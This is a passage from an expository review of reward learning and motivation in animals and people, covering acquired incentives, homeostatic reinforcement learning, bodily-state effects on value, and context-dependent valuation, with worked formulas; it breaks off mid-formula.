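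Rats can also work for a cue because of the particular food it brings to mind. Burke and colleagues showed this with two flavours that rats liked equally, such as banana and grape. They first trained rats that a light predicted grape pellets. They then presented a sound together with the light, followed by banana pellets. The light already predicted something just as good, so the sound could not gain any general value, for the same reason as in Kamin's blocking experiment. But the light did not predict banana, so the sound could become a sign of banana in particular. Five rats worked for this sound about as hard as for an ordinary cue. In a related experiment by the same group, rats stopped working for such a sound after the researchers devalued the food.

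Animals probably value an ordinary cue both as a means to a particular reward and in itself. Rigoli cites a further study by Burke's group (2008) that supports this division. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, no longer treated a cue as a means to a particular food, but they could still value a cue in itself.

Rescorla found that a cue linked to food only through another cue can depend less on the food's value. He first taught animals that a visual cue meant food. Next he played a tone before the visual cue, without giving any food. He then devalued the food, for example by letting the animals eat their fill. They stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone.

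The temporal-difference rule does not predict this pattern. Devaluing the food while the cues are absent produces no error after either cue, so both should keep their values until the animal meets them again. An animal that worked out the consequences of each cue afresh would lose interest in both. The animals' behaviour suggests that they treated the visual cue partly as a sign of food but valued the tone without linking it to food. One likely reason is that no food was present when the tone gained its value, so the animals had no chance to connect the two directly.

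Rescorla measured how the animals reacted to the cues, not how hard they would work for them. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has yet run the lever test with the more distant cue. The difference in measures may also explain why the nearer cue lost its effect in Rescorla's experiment but kept it in Parkinson's. Rigoli interprets the nearer cue as both a means and an end, so that the result depends on which role the test detects.

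### Acquired punishments and safety signals

Bad events spread their value in the same way. Rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a cue for electric shock, even when no shock follows. In a gambling task, people avoided options whose payouts came with a cue previously paired with something unpleasant. Rescorla taught rats that one cue predicted shock and that a second cue predicted the first. He then repeatedly presented the first cue without shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but they still reacted to the second.

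A cue can also gain value by predicting that something will not happen. Suppose a rat has learned to expect shocks in a chamber, so the chamber has a value of −0.6. A new cue with a value of 0 comes on, and no shock follows. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the prediction is the sum of the two values, −0.6, and the outcome is 0, so the error is +0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the cue's value rises to +0.3, making it a safety signal even though it has never been paired with a reward.

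Animals choose options that lead to safety signals, but Rigoli notes that nobody has shown they want the signal for itself rather than for the safety it predicts. To find out, researchers would need a version of Parkinson's test in which the shock no longer matters to the animal.

Conversely, animals can learn to avoid a cue that predicts the absence of an expected reward. Burton and Balleine report that rats readily learn to escape from a cue that has accompanied the omission of food. Similarly, pigeons preferred a food cue alone to the same cue combined with a cue for no food. Evidence also suggests that disappointment and danger share a mechanism. When a cue for missing food is already present, rats learn less about a new cue for shock, as if the first cue already predicted something equally bad.

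### Rigoli's acquired incentives

Rigoli combines these findings into an account of how new ends arise. To plan, a person needs a reward function as well as beliefs about what her actions lead to. Most theories include only innate incentives in the reward function. Rigoli argues that conditioning adds acquired incentives in two steps. First, a neutral cue gains a stored value by a rule such as Rescorla and Wagner's. Second, when the person later plans, she treats that value as a reason to seek the cue, even if she no longer wants whatever originally gave the cue its value.

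Rigoli argues that an animal that wanted only food and safety would have to plan every action all the way to those ends. A chess player cannot calculate every line to checkmate, so she aims for nearer goals such as winning a piece. Similarly, if money leads to good things in most situations, simply seeking money saves effort. This benefit outweighs the occasional mistake, such as an animal seeking a tone associated with juice that makes it ill.

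It is less clear how far this account applies beyond lights and tones. B. F. Skinner suggested that money and praise are especially powerful because they accompany many different innate rewards, but experiments support this only modestly. Abstract ends are even harder to explain this way. Someone might learn through approval to enjoy attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to her parents, then infer that she values respect for tradition and seek it in new situations. Rigoli offers this as untested speculation.

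People may also acquire ends by adopting those they see others pursue, without being rewarded themselves. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning. For example, a child who sees another child collecting bottle tops may begin to want them for their own sake. This differs from learning a new means to something one already wants, as when a child sees another get sweets for tidying up.

Most of the evidence has other explanations, as Rigoli admits. In one experiment, people who read about someone trying to earn money worked harder for money themselves, but only if they already cared about it. In another, volunteers chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones on behalf of a partner, who told them after each choice what he would have preferred. Their own later choices moved towards the partner's. But the partner's approval may have rewarded them for choosing his way, which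 would be ordinary conditioning. In a third, people who watched someone else choose a symbol, but didn't learn the result, were more likely to choose it themselves. The symbols led to money, so they may have thought the other person knew which one paid better.

Rigoli considers an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek the best evidence. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc whenever they did a task correctly, but the discs did not affect their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children were doing. Afterwards, the discs improved the performance of the children who had watched.

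Rigoli concludes that the children now wanted the discs for themselves, since the discs had never led to anything else. This seems too strong. A child who sees others collecting discs may reasonably guess that discs are good for something. Or she may want what the other children have as a means to belonging. Telling the children that the discs were worthless, or testing each child alone much later, would help separate these possibilities. Rigoli acknowledges that few studies have isolated this kind of learning, and that nobody knows whether it fades without repeated observation or works better when the other person resembles the observer.

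### Mill on money and virtue

John Stuart Mill described a similar change in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people first want it for what it buys. But many come to want money for itself, and their desire to have it can keep growing even as they want the things it buys less. Their case is close to that of the rat in Parkinson's test. Mill said the same of power, fame and virtue. He thought people first value virtue because it brings pleasure and protects them from pain, and through this association can come to value it for itself.

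Mill needed this argument to defend his view that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. Critics had objected that some people desire virtue for its own sake. He agreed, but replied that virtue has become part of happiness for these people, so they feel pleasure at having it and pain at lacking it.

The animal experiments support only part of this. They show that an animal will work for something that began as a sign of reward, but not that the animal enjoys having it. Because wanting and liking are partly separate, a rat could strongly want a tone that gives it no pleasure, and some misers could want money in the same way. Virtue is also an abstract idea, and Rigoli's suggestion about tradition comes closest in this research to explaining how a person could come to want it.

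### Habits, outdated estimates or new ends

Mill also noticed that people can keep pursuing something out of habit long after they have stopped thinking of any pleasure in it. This suggests another explanation for the experiments. Psychologists define a habit as a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. The usual sign is that the animal keeps responding after the outcome has lost its value. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing a lever after the researchers had made its food outcome sickening. They visited the food tray less, which indicates that the food had lost its value to them. The rats probably had not come to value lever pressing for itself.

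Burke's rats learned to press the lever because pressing it produced the cue. A habit of this kind cannot explain that result, because habits form through repetition and the rats had never pressed the lever before the food lost its value.

Burton and Balleine distinguish reward, a goal that an animal pursues because of its value, from reinforcement, which only strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. The cue in Burke and colleagues' experiment might have strengthened the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it without being a goal for the rat. Researchers could test this by letting rats learn to press for the cue, making the cue unpleasant away from the lever, and then checking whether the rats press less even before they encounter the cue again. Burke and colleagues did not run this test, so their experiment shows that rats can learn an action because of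 the cue's value, but not that they were pressing in order to get the cue.

The other objection is that the cue's value is just out of date. A temporal-difference learner stores, or caches, one number for each state and does not record where the number came from. When the juice becomes sickening, the light keeps its value of 0.875 until the learner updates it. On this view the rat has no new end. It is still seeking reward, using an old estimate of where to find it. Rigoli considers the objection too strict, because a learned reward function has to get its values from somewhere, and a stored value that no longer depends on its source is what one would expect such a function to contain.

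That reply settles how to use the words, but estimates and ends also differ in fact. New evidence should correct an estimate. If the light keeps appearing without juice, the rule halves the light's value each time, from 0.875 to 0.44 to 0.22. Real conditioned reinforcers also fade when animals repeatedly get them without the original reward, whereas sweetness can stay attractive without leading to anything else. By this standard, the rat's tone is closer to an estimate than to an end, though animals may stop working for a cue in one place and still value it in another.

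The same standard is harder to apply to people, because they rarely get the evidence that would correct their values. Money can still buy things while the miser saves it, and honesty usually continues to earn approval. Rigoli cites evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them, which could mean either that these values have become ends or that people are still rewarded for them. Rigoli also allows that these values may shift after a radical change such as migration. This slightly favours the second explanation, since a migrant may find that people no longer reward what she learned to value at home.

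## How the state of the body changes what is good

Sea water tastes nasty to most people but becomes pleasant to someone short of sodium. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* lists this alongside more familiar cases: food is more pleasant when we are hungry, water when we are thirsty, warmth when we are cold and coolness when we are hot. This effect is called alliesthesia. Bodily state is one of the easier kinds of context to study, because experimenters can alter it with a missed meal or an injection.

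### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put the effect into a formula. They describe the inside of the body as a list of levels, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point where it ideally stays. Drive is the distance of the levels from their set points. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers drive:

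r = D(before) − D(after)

For a single level h with a set point of 10, a simple version of drive is the squared distance:

D(h) = (10 − h)²

Suppose an animal's energy level is h and a piece of food adds 3 units. An animal at level 4 moves to level 7, so its drive falls from 36 to 9 and the reward is 27. An animal at level 9 moves to level 12, beyond the set point of 10. Its drive rises from 1 to 4, so the reward is −3 and the same food is a punishment. The reward from this food is 51 − 6h, which is zero at level 8.5.

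The reward also depends on the size of the meal. At level 7, a meal of 3 units gives a reward of 9, a meal of 6 units gives 0, and a meal of 8 units gives −16. Older models multiply the size of a reward by the animal's need, so in those models a bigger meal is always better for a slightly hungry animal. Offering such animals oversized portions could distinguish the two kinds of model, provided the animals couldn't leave some of the food.

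The full formula covers several needs at once:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ* is the set point for level hᵢ. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is again the squared distance from its set point, so the reward for the food is still 27 for the animal at level 4. But if that animal is also 6 units short of water, eating lowers its drive from about 50.9 to 37.1, and the reward falls to about 13.8. Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n > m > 1 partly so that one unmet need reduces the reward for meeting another, because real needs compete. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

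The formula also avoids the circular definition in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek, because Keramati and Gutkin define reward by physiology. They prove that if an agent discounts later rewards, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. This would not hold without discounting. An animal that starves from level 4 down to level 1 and then eats its way back would lose 45 and regain 45, so its total reward would be the same as if it had stayed at level 4. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the later gain counts for only 40.5, which leaves a net loss of 4.5.

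Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that reward is a reduction in drive. His theory could not easily explain why food injected into a vein reduces need but is not rewarding, or why saccharin is rewarding but supplies no energy. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the animal uses taste and smell to estimate how much an outcome will help, and that the reward depends on this estimate. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals worked for water in the mouth but not for water delivered through a tube into the stomach, even though both satisfied their thirst equally well.

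The formula is less clear about what an animal does before it tastes anything, because it is compatible with two kinds of learner. A rat that has always pressed a lever while hungry may have stored the reward that pressing used to bring, in which case it will keep pressing the first time it is full. If the rat instead predicts the food and works out the reward from its current energy level, it should stop at once.

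### Finding out what food is worth when full

Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. As Rigoli recounts, Balleine then fed one group until it was full and kept the other hungry. When pressing no longer produced anything, both groups pressed equally often. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had eaten this food only when hungry, so they had to eat it when full to learn that they didn't want it then.

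The same is true when animals go from not hungry to hungry. Burton and Balleine report that rats trained to press a lever when they were not hungry did not press more when they became hungry, until they had eaten the food while hungry.

A version with thirst makes it harder to attribute these results to general changes in energy or alertness. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for dry food pellets and the other for a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats switched to the action that earned the sugar solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. A rat that could work out the consequences would have switched without that experience.

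Other researchers have found this kind of incentive learning with warmth, sexual rewards and the effects of drugs. It also applies to food that has made an animal ill. *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a 1991 paper by Balleine and Anthony Dickinson on rats that learned to press for sugar water and then became sick after drinking it. Their aversion did not affect their pressing until they had contact with the sugar water again.

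These experiments are consistent with the claim that preferences depend on context, although the sated rats behaved as if their fullness made no difference until they had the relevant experience. In the notation V(x, c), they at first had a value for food when hungry but none for food when full, so they used the one they had.

Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, studied how the brain updates the value of a reward when the body's state changes. Their mice pressed one lever to gain access to a second, which delivered sugar water. During training, the mice went without food for only two hours before each session. The researchers later kept some of them without food for 16 hours, then gave them free sugar water for an hour. The next day, when these mice were just as hungry, they pressed the first lever more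 than they had in training, although pressing no longer earned anything.

Mice that were equally hungry but had not had the free sugar water did not show this increase. It made little difference whether the mice drank the sugar water in the training box or elsewhere, so they had learned something about the sugar water and not just become more excited by the box or the lever. When the researchers trained mice after 16 hours without food and then cut this to two hours, an hour with the sugar water made them press the lever less.

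In other mice, the researchers used a drug to dampen the orbitofrontal cortex during that hour only. The hungrier mice still licked more, which suggests that the sugar water tasted better to them. But the next day, when the region was working normally again, they pressed no more than they had in training. They pressed more only once pressing earned sugar water again. Similarly, mice that had become less hungry licked less while the region was dampened, but did not press less the next day.

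An outcome can thus become more or less pleasant without changing the value the animal uses to decide what to do. Dickinson and Balleine think the animal learns the new value through the pleasure it feels while eating. The orbitofrontal cortex seems to help with this update, but it is less certain that it has to be active during drinking. Baltz and colleagues silenced it only while mice drank, and compared each mouse with a partner whose silencing came at unrelated times. Six of the eight pairs differed in the expected direction, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

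### Wanting salt for the first time

Experiments with salt gave a very different result. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so they never experience a shortage. Researchers can create one overnight with injections that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. This bodily state is new to the rats, so they cannot have learned what anything is worth in it.

Amy Tindell and colleagues taught rats that one tone meant a squirt into the mouth of water about three times as salty as the sea. A second tone meant sugar water and a third meant nothing. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes how neurons responded in the ventral pallidum, a deep brain region through which many reward signals pass. In the rats' normal state, these neurons fired strongly only to the sugar tone. Tindell's team then gave the rats injections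 that depleted their bodies of salt, and played the tones again without letting them taste anything. The neurons now fired to the salt tone at least as much as to the sugar tone.

Neurons firing doesn't show that the rats wanted anything. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, therefore replaced the tones with something that rats could approach or avoid. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound before each squirt of intensely salty water. A lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. All 12 rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared. The rats had experienced at least 50 pairings before the researchers gave them the injections.

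The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The first time it came out, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. One rat went to the spot before the lever was out. Most of the rats also made some of the licking movements that rats make to pleasant tastes. They were no keener than before on the sugar lever, and their behaviour towards the lever that predicted nothing did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more active. Once the rats' sodium levels returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the intense salt since the day of the test.

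Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a metal lever attractive. That might help explain why they nibbled the salt lever, but not why they suddenly preferred it to the lever that predicted nothing.

A learner using the temporal-difference rule would have kept avoiding the salt lever, because nothing since training had corrected the lever's negative value. The rats must have combined what they had learned with their current need. They did this without the experience that Balleine's sated rats required, so the two sets of experiments appear to conflict.

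### Why a cue can change value before an action does

Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula for the sudden change. A factor κ represents the current bodily state and equals 1 when that state is the same as in training. A cue with a learned value V produces a motivation of either κV or V + log κ, depending on the case. Suppose the salt cue has a learned value of −1.3 and sodium deficiency raises κ to 5. Multiplying gives −6.5, so the cue would become more repulsive. Adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, gives +0.3, so the cue becomes attractive.

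The additive version fits the result but describes it more than it explains it, as Peter Dayan and Kent Berridge, who co-authored the formula, point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014). A stored value doesn't record where it came from, yet sodium deficiency changed the rats' reaction only to the salt lever. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the lever reminded the rats of the taste of salt as well as signaling that something bad was coming, and that the rats' current state then determined whether the taste was good or bad. They admit that nobody had fully worked out how the brain performs this calculation. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* later extended Keramati and Gutkin's theory to address the question.

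Dayan and Berridge reconcile the salt experiments with Balleine's by distinguishing responses to cues from actions aimed at a goal. The rats nibbled the salt lever even though the metal was not salty and pressing it had never produced salt. The cue triggered the nibbling directly, which makes it a Pavlovian response, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. Balleine's rats, by contrast, had learned to press a lever to get food. Dayan and Berridge propose that the state of the body directly affects how strongly a cue attracts an animal, while the value of a goal depends on what the animal remembers of consuming it in that state. Burton and Balleine draw the same distinction and add that hunger also affects habits directly.

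A simpler explanation is that salt is special. Rats may be born with a liking for salt that appears whenever they lack sodium, whereas they have to learn how food relates to hunger, much as rat pups have to learn that water relieves thirst. But Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which sodium-deficient rats did not perform actions that had previously earned salt until they had tasted salt in that state. If so, cues and actions differ even when the reward is salt in both cases.

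In other experiments, however, some rats with a new sodium deficiency did press more on a lever that had earned them salt. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever was also a cue for salt, so the rats were drawn to the lever itself as well as pressing it to get salt. This is plausible, but it makes the proposal hard to test, because most actions involve an object that can become a cue. By the same reasoning, the food lever in Balleine's experiment should have attracted the rats less when they were full, yet they pressed it as much as ever. A better test would use a cue that the animal cannot approach, like Tindell's tones, and an action that isn't directed at any particular object.

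Brain experiments give the proposal some independent support. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment in which rats still adjusted to a new salt appetite without their neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that includes the orbitofrontal cortex. So the neocortex is not necessary for that adjustment, although the orbitofrontal cortex was among the regions that became more active in Robinson and Berridge's rats. But mice could not update the value of sugar water for later decisions when activity in their orbitofrontal cortex was dampened.

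The evidence about dopamine is more mixed. According to Dayan and Berridge, drugs that block dopamine weaken attraction to cues but leave incentive learning intact. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the response of dopamine neurons to the taste of salt depended on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite, although it affected how much water the animals drank. This makes it less likely that dopamine in this region turns a need for sodium into a desire for salt. It doesn't contradict the proposal outright, because salt appetite is not the same as attraction to a cue for salt. Dayan and Berridge themselves say "the case is still open".

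Dayan and Berridge's account also has to explain why rats will work for a food cue even after the food has made them ill. If cues bring particular outcomes to mind, a cue for sickening food should become less attractive. They offer two possible reasons why it sometimes doesn't. One is that hunger or sodium deficiency acts directly on the brain's motivational circuits, while illness only adds a bad association to a food that already has many good ones. The other is that the memory of the outcome becomes vaguer with long training. Someone who smells cooking in the street may feel hungry without knowing what the dish is. Similarly, a well-trained rat may expect "something tasty" from the cue, and its aversion to one particular food may not affect that expectation.

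Keramati and Gutkin raise another difficulty: animals respond to needs they don't yet have. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In one experiment, a cue came before a daily injection of alcohol, and the fall in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Their temperature was still normal when the cue appeared, so a formula that adjusts a cue's value by the present need doesn't explain why they did this. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, they learn it because warming up early keeps them closer to the set point later. The relevant context can therefore include the bodily state an animal is about to be in.

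### How surroundings can switch appetite to fear

Things other than the state of the body can also reverse a reaction without new learning. The taste experiments on mice suggested that the brain has separate circuits for good and bad. Berridge has asked whether all the brain's valence circuits are fixed "modules" of this kind, or whether some have "modes", so that the same circuit can produce attraction in one situation and fear in another.

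The best-known evidence for modes comes from the nucleus accumbens. In 2008, Sheila Reynolds and Berridge injected rats at different sites in one part of this region with tiny amounts of a drug that blocks some of the signals neurons there receive. In an ordinary laboratory room, injections towards the front made the rats eat much more than usual. Injections towards the back produced fearful behaviour, such as flinging bedding forward with their forepaws, as wild rodents do to ward off a threat. Injections in between could produce some of each.

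Reynolds and Berridge then repeated the injections in different surroundings. In a dim, quiet room that resembled the rats' home, the sites that produced eating extended further back and filled about 90 percent of the area. In a bright room with loud music, the sites that produced fear extended further forward and filled about 90 percent of it. At many sites, the same drug therefore produced eating in one room and fear in the other.

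Dayan and Berridge note that both the appetite and the fear produced in this way require normal levels of dopamine. Jocelyn Richard and Berridge later found that the eating needed only D1, one of the two main types of dopamine receptor, while the fear needed both D1 and D2. The surroundings may therefore change both which receptors matter at a given site and which behaviour the site produces.

These results show that the valence of a site is not fixed, but they don't rule out smaller modules with a fixed valence. Even a tiny injection affects many neurons. Some of them might always promote eating and others always promote fear, with the surroundings determining which group prevails. Recording from the same neurons in both rooms would help to settle this. The taste pathways are good evidence that some circuits have a fairly stable valence, and the accumbens experiments are good evidence that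 stress can change what a larger region does. The rats didn't have to learn anything new about the food in either room before they ate it or became afraid.

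## How the alternatives on offer change what an outcome is worth

A child who normally enjoys juice may be disappointed with it when she could have had a milkshake, which she likes more, even though neither the juice nor her body has changed. People and animals also learn to value things less when they encounter them alongside better ones, and may keep choosing by that lower value after the better ones are gone.

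### Learning in pairs and choosing across them

Much of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. People see pairs of unfamiliar symbols on a screen, choose one from each pair and find out how many points it earns. After many rounds, most know which symbol in each pair is better. They then choose between symbols from different pairs, which they have never seen together.

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reanalysed an experiment in which Bavard and colleagues had 800 people choose between paired symbols. In some pairs, each symbol paid either 10 points or nothing, and in others, either 1 point or nothing. The better symbol in each pair paid out 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent. When people had to choose between the worse 10-point symbol, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better 1-point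 symbol, worth 0.75, they chose the 10-point symbol only 42 percent of the time.

Gold and colleagues found something similar with losses in 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder. One symbol sometimes won money and never lost any, but it had been paired with a better one. Another sometimes lost money and never won any, but it had been paired with a worse one. When choosing between these two symbols, people picked the first only about 40 percent of the time.

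One explanation is range adaptation. On this account, people rescale each outcome x by the best and worst outcomes in its context:

score = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

When two options give rewards of 1 and 3, the better one scores (3 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 1. When the rewards are 6 and 10, the worse option scores (6 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0 and the better one scores 1. A learner that stored only these scores would later choose 3 over 6 and be indifferent between 3 and 10.

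People are not as extreme as this. Bavard's participants chose correctly in 62 percent of all the test trials, so they had learned something about how much the symbols paid. Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, therefore mix two scores, one calculated over all the outcomes in the experiment and one over the outcomes currently on offer:

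value = (1 − w) × overall score + w × local score

Over the whole range from 1 to 10, an outcome of 3 scores 2/9 and an outcome of 6 scores 5/9. When the weight on the local comparison is w = 0.25, both have a value of about 0.42. A learner that gives the local comparison more than a quarter of the weight will therefore choose 3 over 6.

Hayes and Touchard estimated w for 50 people. In one test, the better symbol from a poor pair averaged 18 points and the worse symbol from a rich pair averaged 21. Most people relied heavily on the local comparison and did badly in tests of this kind. A smaller group learned something close to the absolute values, which an average over all 50 people would not show.

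### Reaching a goal or repeating a choice

Molinaro and Collins offer another explanation. They propose that people set themselves the goal of picking the best option available, and that reaching this goal is rewarding in itself:

reward = ω × goal + (1 − ω) × points

The goal term is 1 if the person got the best outcome on offer and 0 otherwise. Points are on the same scale, so the largest payment also counts as 1. The weight ω averaged about 0.5 in three earlier data sets and in a new experiment.

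With only two options, this account is hard to distinguish from range adaptation, because both give the better outcome a value of 1 and the worse one a value of 0. Molinaro and Collins therefore taught 50 people about two sets of three symbols. In each set, the symbols gave about 14, 50 and 86 points. Both middle symbols score (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 0.5, so range adaptation predicts no preference between them.

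But the symbols sometimes appeared in pairs. The middle symbol of the first set appeared 20 times with the low symbol, so people could reach their goal by choosing it. The middle symbol of the second set appeared 20 times with the high symbol, and was never the best option available. People later chose the first middle symbol over the second 76 percent of the time. They also estimated that it gave about 56 points, compared with 39 for the second. Molinaro and Collins found the same preference in two further groups.

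This counts against range adaptation only if people treated all three symbols as one context. If they treated each display of two symbols as a separate context, the first middle symbol scored 1 and the second scored 0, so range adaptation correctly predicts the preference. In one of the repeat experiments, Molinaro and Collins left the third symbol and its payment on the screen even when people could not choose it. The preference remained, which makes this explanation less plausible, but people may still have compared only the symbols they could choose.

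There is also a simpler possibility. People had more reason to choose the first middle symbol during learning, and they may just have been repeating themselves. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, propose that people learn the absolute value of each option and, separately, a bias b towards options they have often chosen. After each choice, the bias changes for the options in that context:

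chosen option: b ← b + η(1 − b)

other options: b ← b + η(0 − b)

Here η is a learning rate, and people choose according to the sum of value and bias. If η is 0.05 and someone always picks the better symbol of a pair, that symbol's bias reaches 0.79 after 30 choices and 0.92 after 50. If two symbols give equal rewards, she should then prefer the one she has chosen more often. The calculation doesn't require her to know what rewards the other symbols would have given.

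Wagner and colleagues tested people on two pairs of symbols. The better symbol in each pair paid out 70 percent of the time, while the worse one paid out 50 percent of the time in the first pair and 40 percent in the second. The better symbol stood out more in the second pair, so people who relied on relative value would prefer it. But people saw the first pair 50 times and the second only 30 times, and at the first test, 71 percent of 49 people chose the better symbol from the first pair. In similar experiments where people saw both pairs equally often and the contrast between the pairs was larger, 73 percent of 94 people had preferred the symbol that stood out more.

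This is good evidence that the number of choices matters, but the extra showings also gave people more information about the first pair. They may have preferred the better symbol in that pair partly because they were more certain of its reward. Wagner and colleagues found that people's ratings varied less for options they had chosen more often, which fits this interpretation.

Wagner and colleagues' model gave the best fit in 12 of 15 data sets, covering about 700 people, and came second in the other three. They did not include Bavard's data from 800 people or Molinaro and Collins's experiment with the middle symbols. Bavard and colleagues had added a habit term to a model of their own data and found that habit alone could not explain choices between payments of very different sizes. Wagner and colleagues point out that the habit term in that model could not exceed 1, while learned values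 went up to about 7.5, so it had little chance of outweighing them.

It is also unclear whether the bias comes from repeating an action or from choosing freely. In one of the experiments that Wagner and colleagues reanalysed, the best option was sometimes unavailable, so people had to choose the second best. The model fitted better when these constrained choices did not add to the bias, although they should have added to it if repetition alone were responsible.

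### Values that form before any choice

Repetition cannot explain why a person prefers one of two things they have chosen equally often. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, taught 98 people (30 on site and 68 online) the values of three coloured coins by showing each coin separately. Two coins were always worth about 50 points and differed by 5, while the third was worth either 18 or 40. After seeing each coin three times, people estimated its value. They gave lower estimates for the two better coins when the third was worth 40 than when it was worth 18, even though they had not yet chosen between any coins.

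People then chose from either two or all three of the coins. If the alternatives present during the choice mattered, adding the third coin should have changed how people divided their choices between the two good ones. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos detected no difference. People's earlier estimates predicted their choices well. However, with only three coins to remember, people may have kept the third in mind even when it was off the screen, so the result might be different with more options.

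Range adaptation does not explain the lower estimates. By the formula above, the best coin scores 1 whatever the worst is worth, but people's estimates of the best coin fell too. (Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos tested a version that divides by the range without subtracting the minimum, which predicts that the estimates should rise.) They propose instead that people compare remembered coins two at a time, and that a coin's value is the number of comparisons it wins. Memory is noisy, so the better coin sometimes loses:

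probability that i beats j = exp(vᵢ/τ) / (exp(vᵢ/τ) + exp(vⱼ/τ))

Here v is a coin's true worth and τ is the amount of noise. With τ = 20, a coin worth 50 beats one worth 18 about 83 percent of the time, but beats one worth 40 only 62 percent of the time. Over 40 comparisons, it wins about 33 times against the coin worth 18 and 25 times against the coin worth 40, so its value is lower in the second case. This model fitted the choices of more than half the participants in each group better than its three rivals did.

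Starlings also learn to value equal outcomes differently without choosing between them. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2013), in *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, trained birds to peck at symbols that brought food after a delay. One context had symbols with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and the other had symbols with delays of 10 and 20 seconds. Only one symbol appeared at a time, so the birds could not choose. The researchers then occasionally offered a choice between two symbols from different contexts.

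The seven birds in the analysis preferred a 5-second wait to a 10-second one. When two symbols both led to a 10-second wait, the birds chose the one that had been the better option in its context 69.7 percent of the time. They had seen both symbols about equally often, so repetition probably doesn't explain the preference.

The birds valued the symbols differently even though they expected the food at the same time for both. To test whether the birds remembered one wait as shorter, the researchers sometimes withheld the food and recorded when the birds pecked fastest. This was close to 10 seconds for both symbols.

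*Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which starlings chose between a 10-second wait that had been the worse option in its context and a 14-second wait that had been the better option in its own. The birds were indifferent, although they preferred the 10-second wait when they had encountered both in the same context. Their choices therefore reflected both the absolute wait and its rank within its context.

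In another experiment, starlings learned about one symbol while hungry and another after eating. They later preferred the symbol they had learned about while hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose. Experiments with pigeons, fish and grasshoppers gave similar results. Like the sated rats that kept pressing for food, these animals used a value they had learned in an earlier bodily state.

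Kacelnik and colleagues conclude that animals assign a value to each option when they encounter it, rather than constructing a preference at the moment of choice. Starlings peck sooner at symbols they value more, even when only one is available. On this account, choosing between two symbols is a race in which each triggers its own response and the bird makes whichever response comes first.

Vasconcelos and colleagues used the birds' response times to single symbols to predict their choices. For the choice between the two 10-second waits, they predicted that the birds would choose the better-ranked symbol 70.3 percent of the time, almost exactly what they observed. For the choice between 5 and 10 seconds, they predicted that the birds would choose the shorter wait 62 percent of the time, but the birds chose it about 80 percent of the time.

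If the responses race, the birds should also take no longer to choose between two options than to respond to one, because the slower response never happens. If the birds instead had to weigh up the options, choosing should take longer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that choosing took no extra time, and in several other experiments animals responded faster when they had two options.

People may still construct some preferences at the moment of choice. Someone comparing two houses from written descriptions has never lived in either, so she has to work out what she thinks of them. Kacelnik and colleagues accept that such decisions may take longer when there are more houses or more features to compare. Their conclusion applies best to things whose value an animal or person has learned from experience.

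### Rewards compared with what one expected

When options come one at a time, there is no alternative in view to compare them with, but there is an expectation. Rigoli, Friston and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian model of context-sensitive value attribution*, propose that the value of a reward R is its difference from the average reward μ expected in that context, multiplied by a factor that depends on uncertainty:

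V(R) = [σ_C² / (σ_C² + σ_R²)] × (R − μ)

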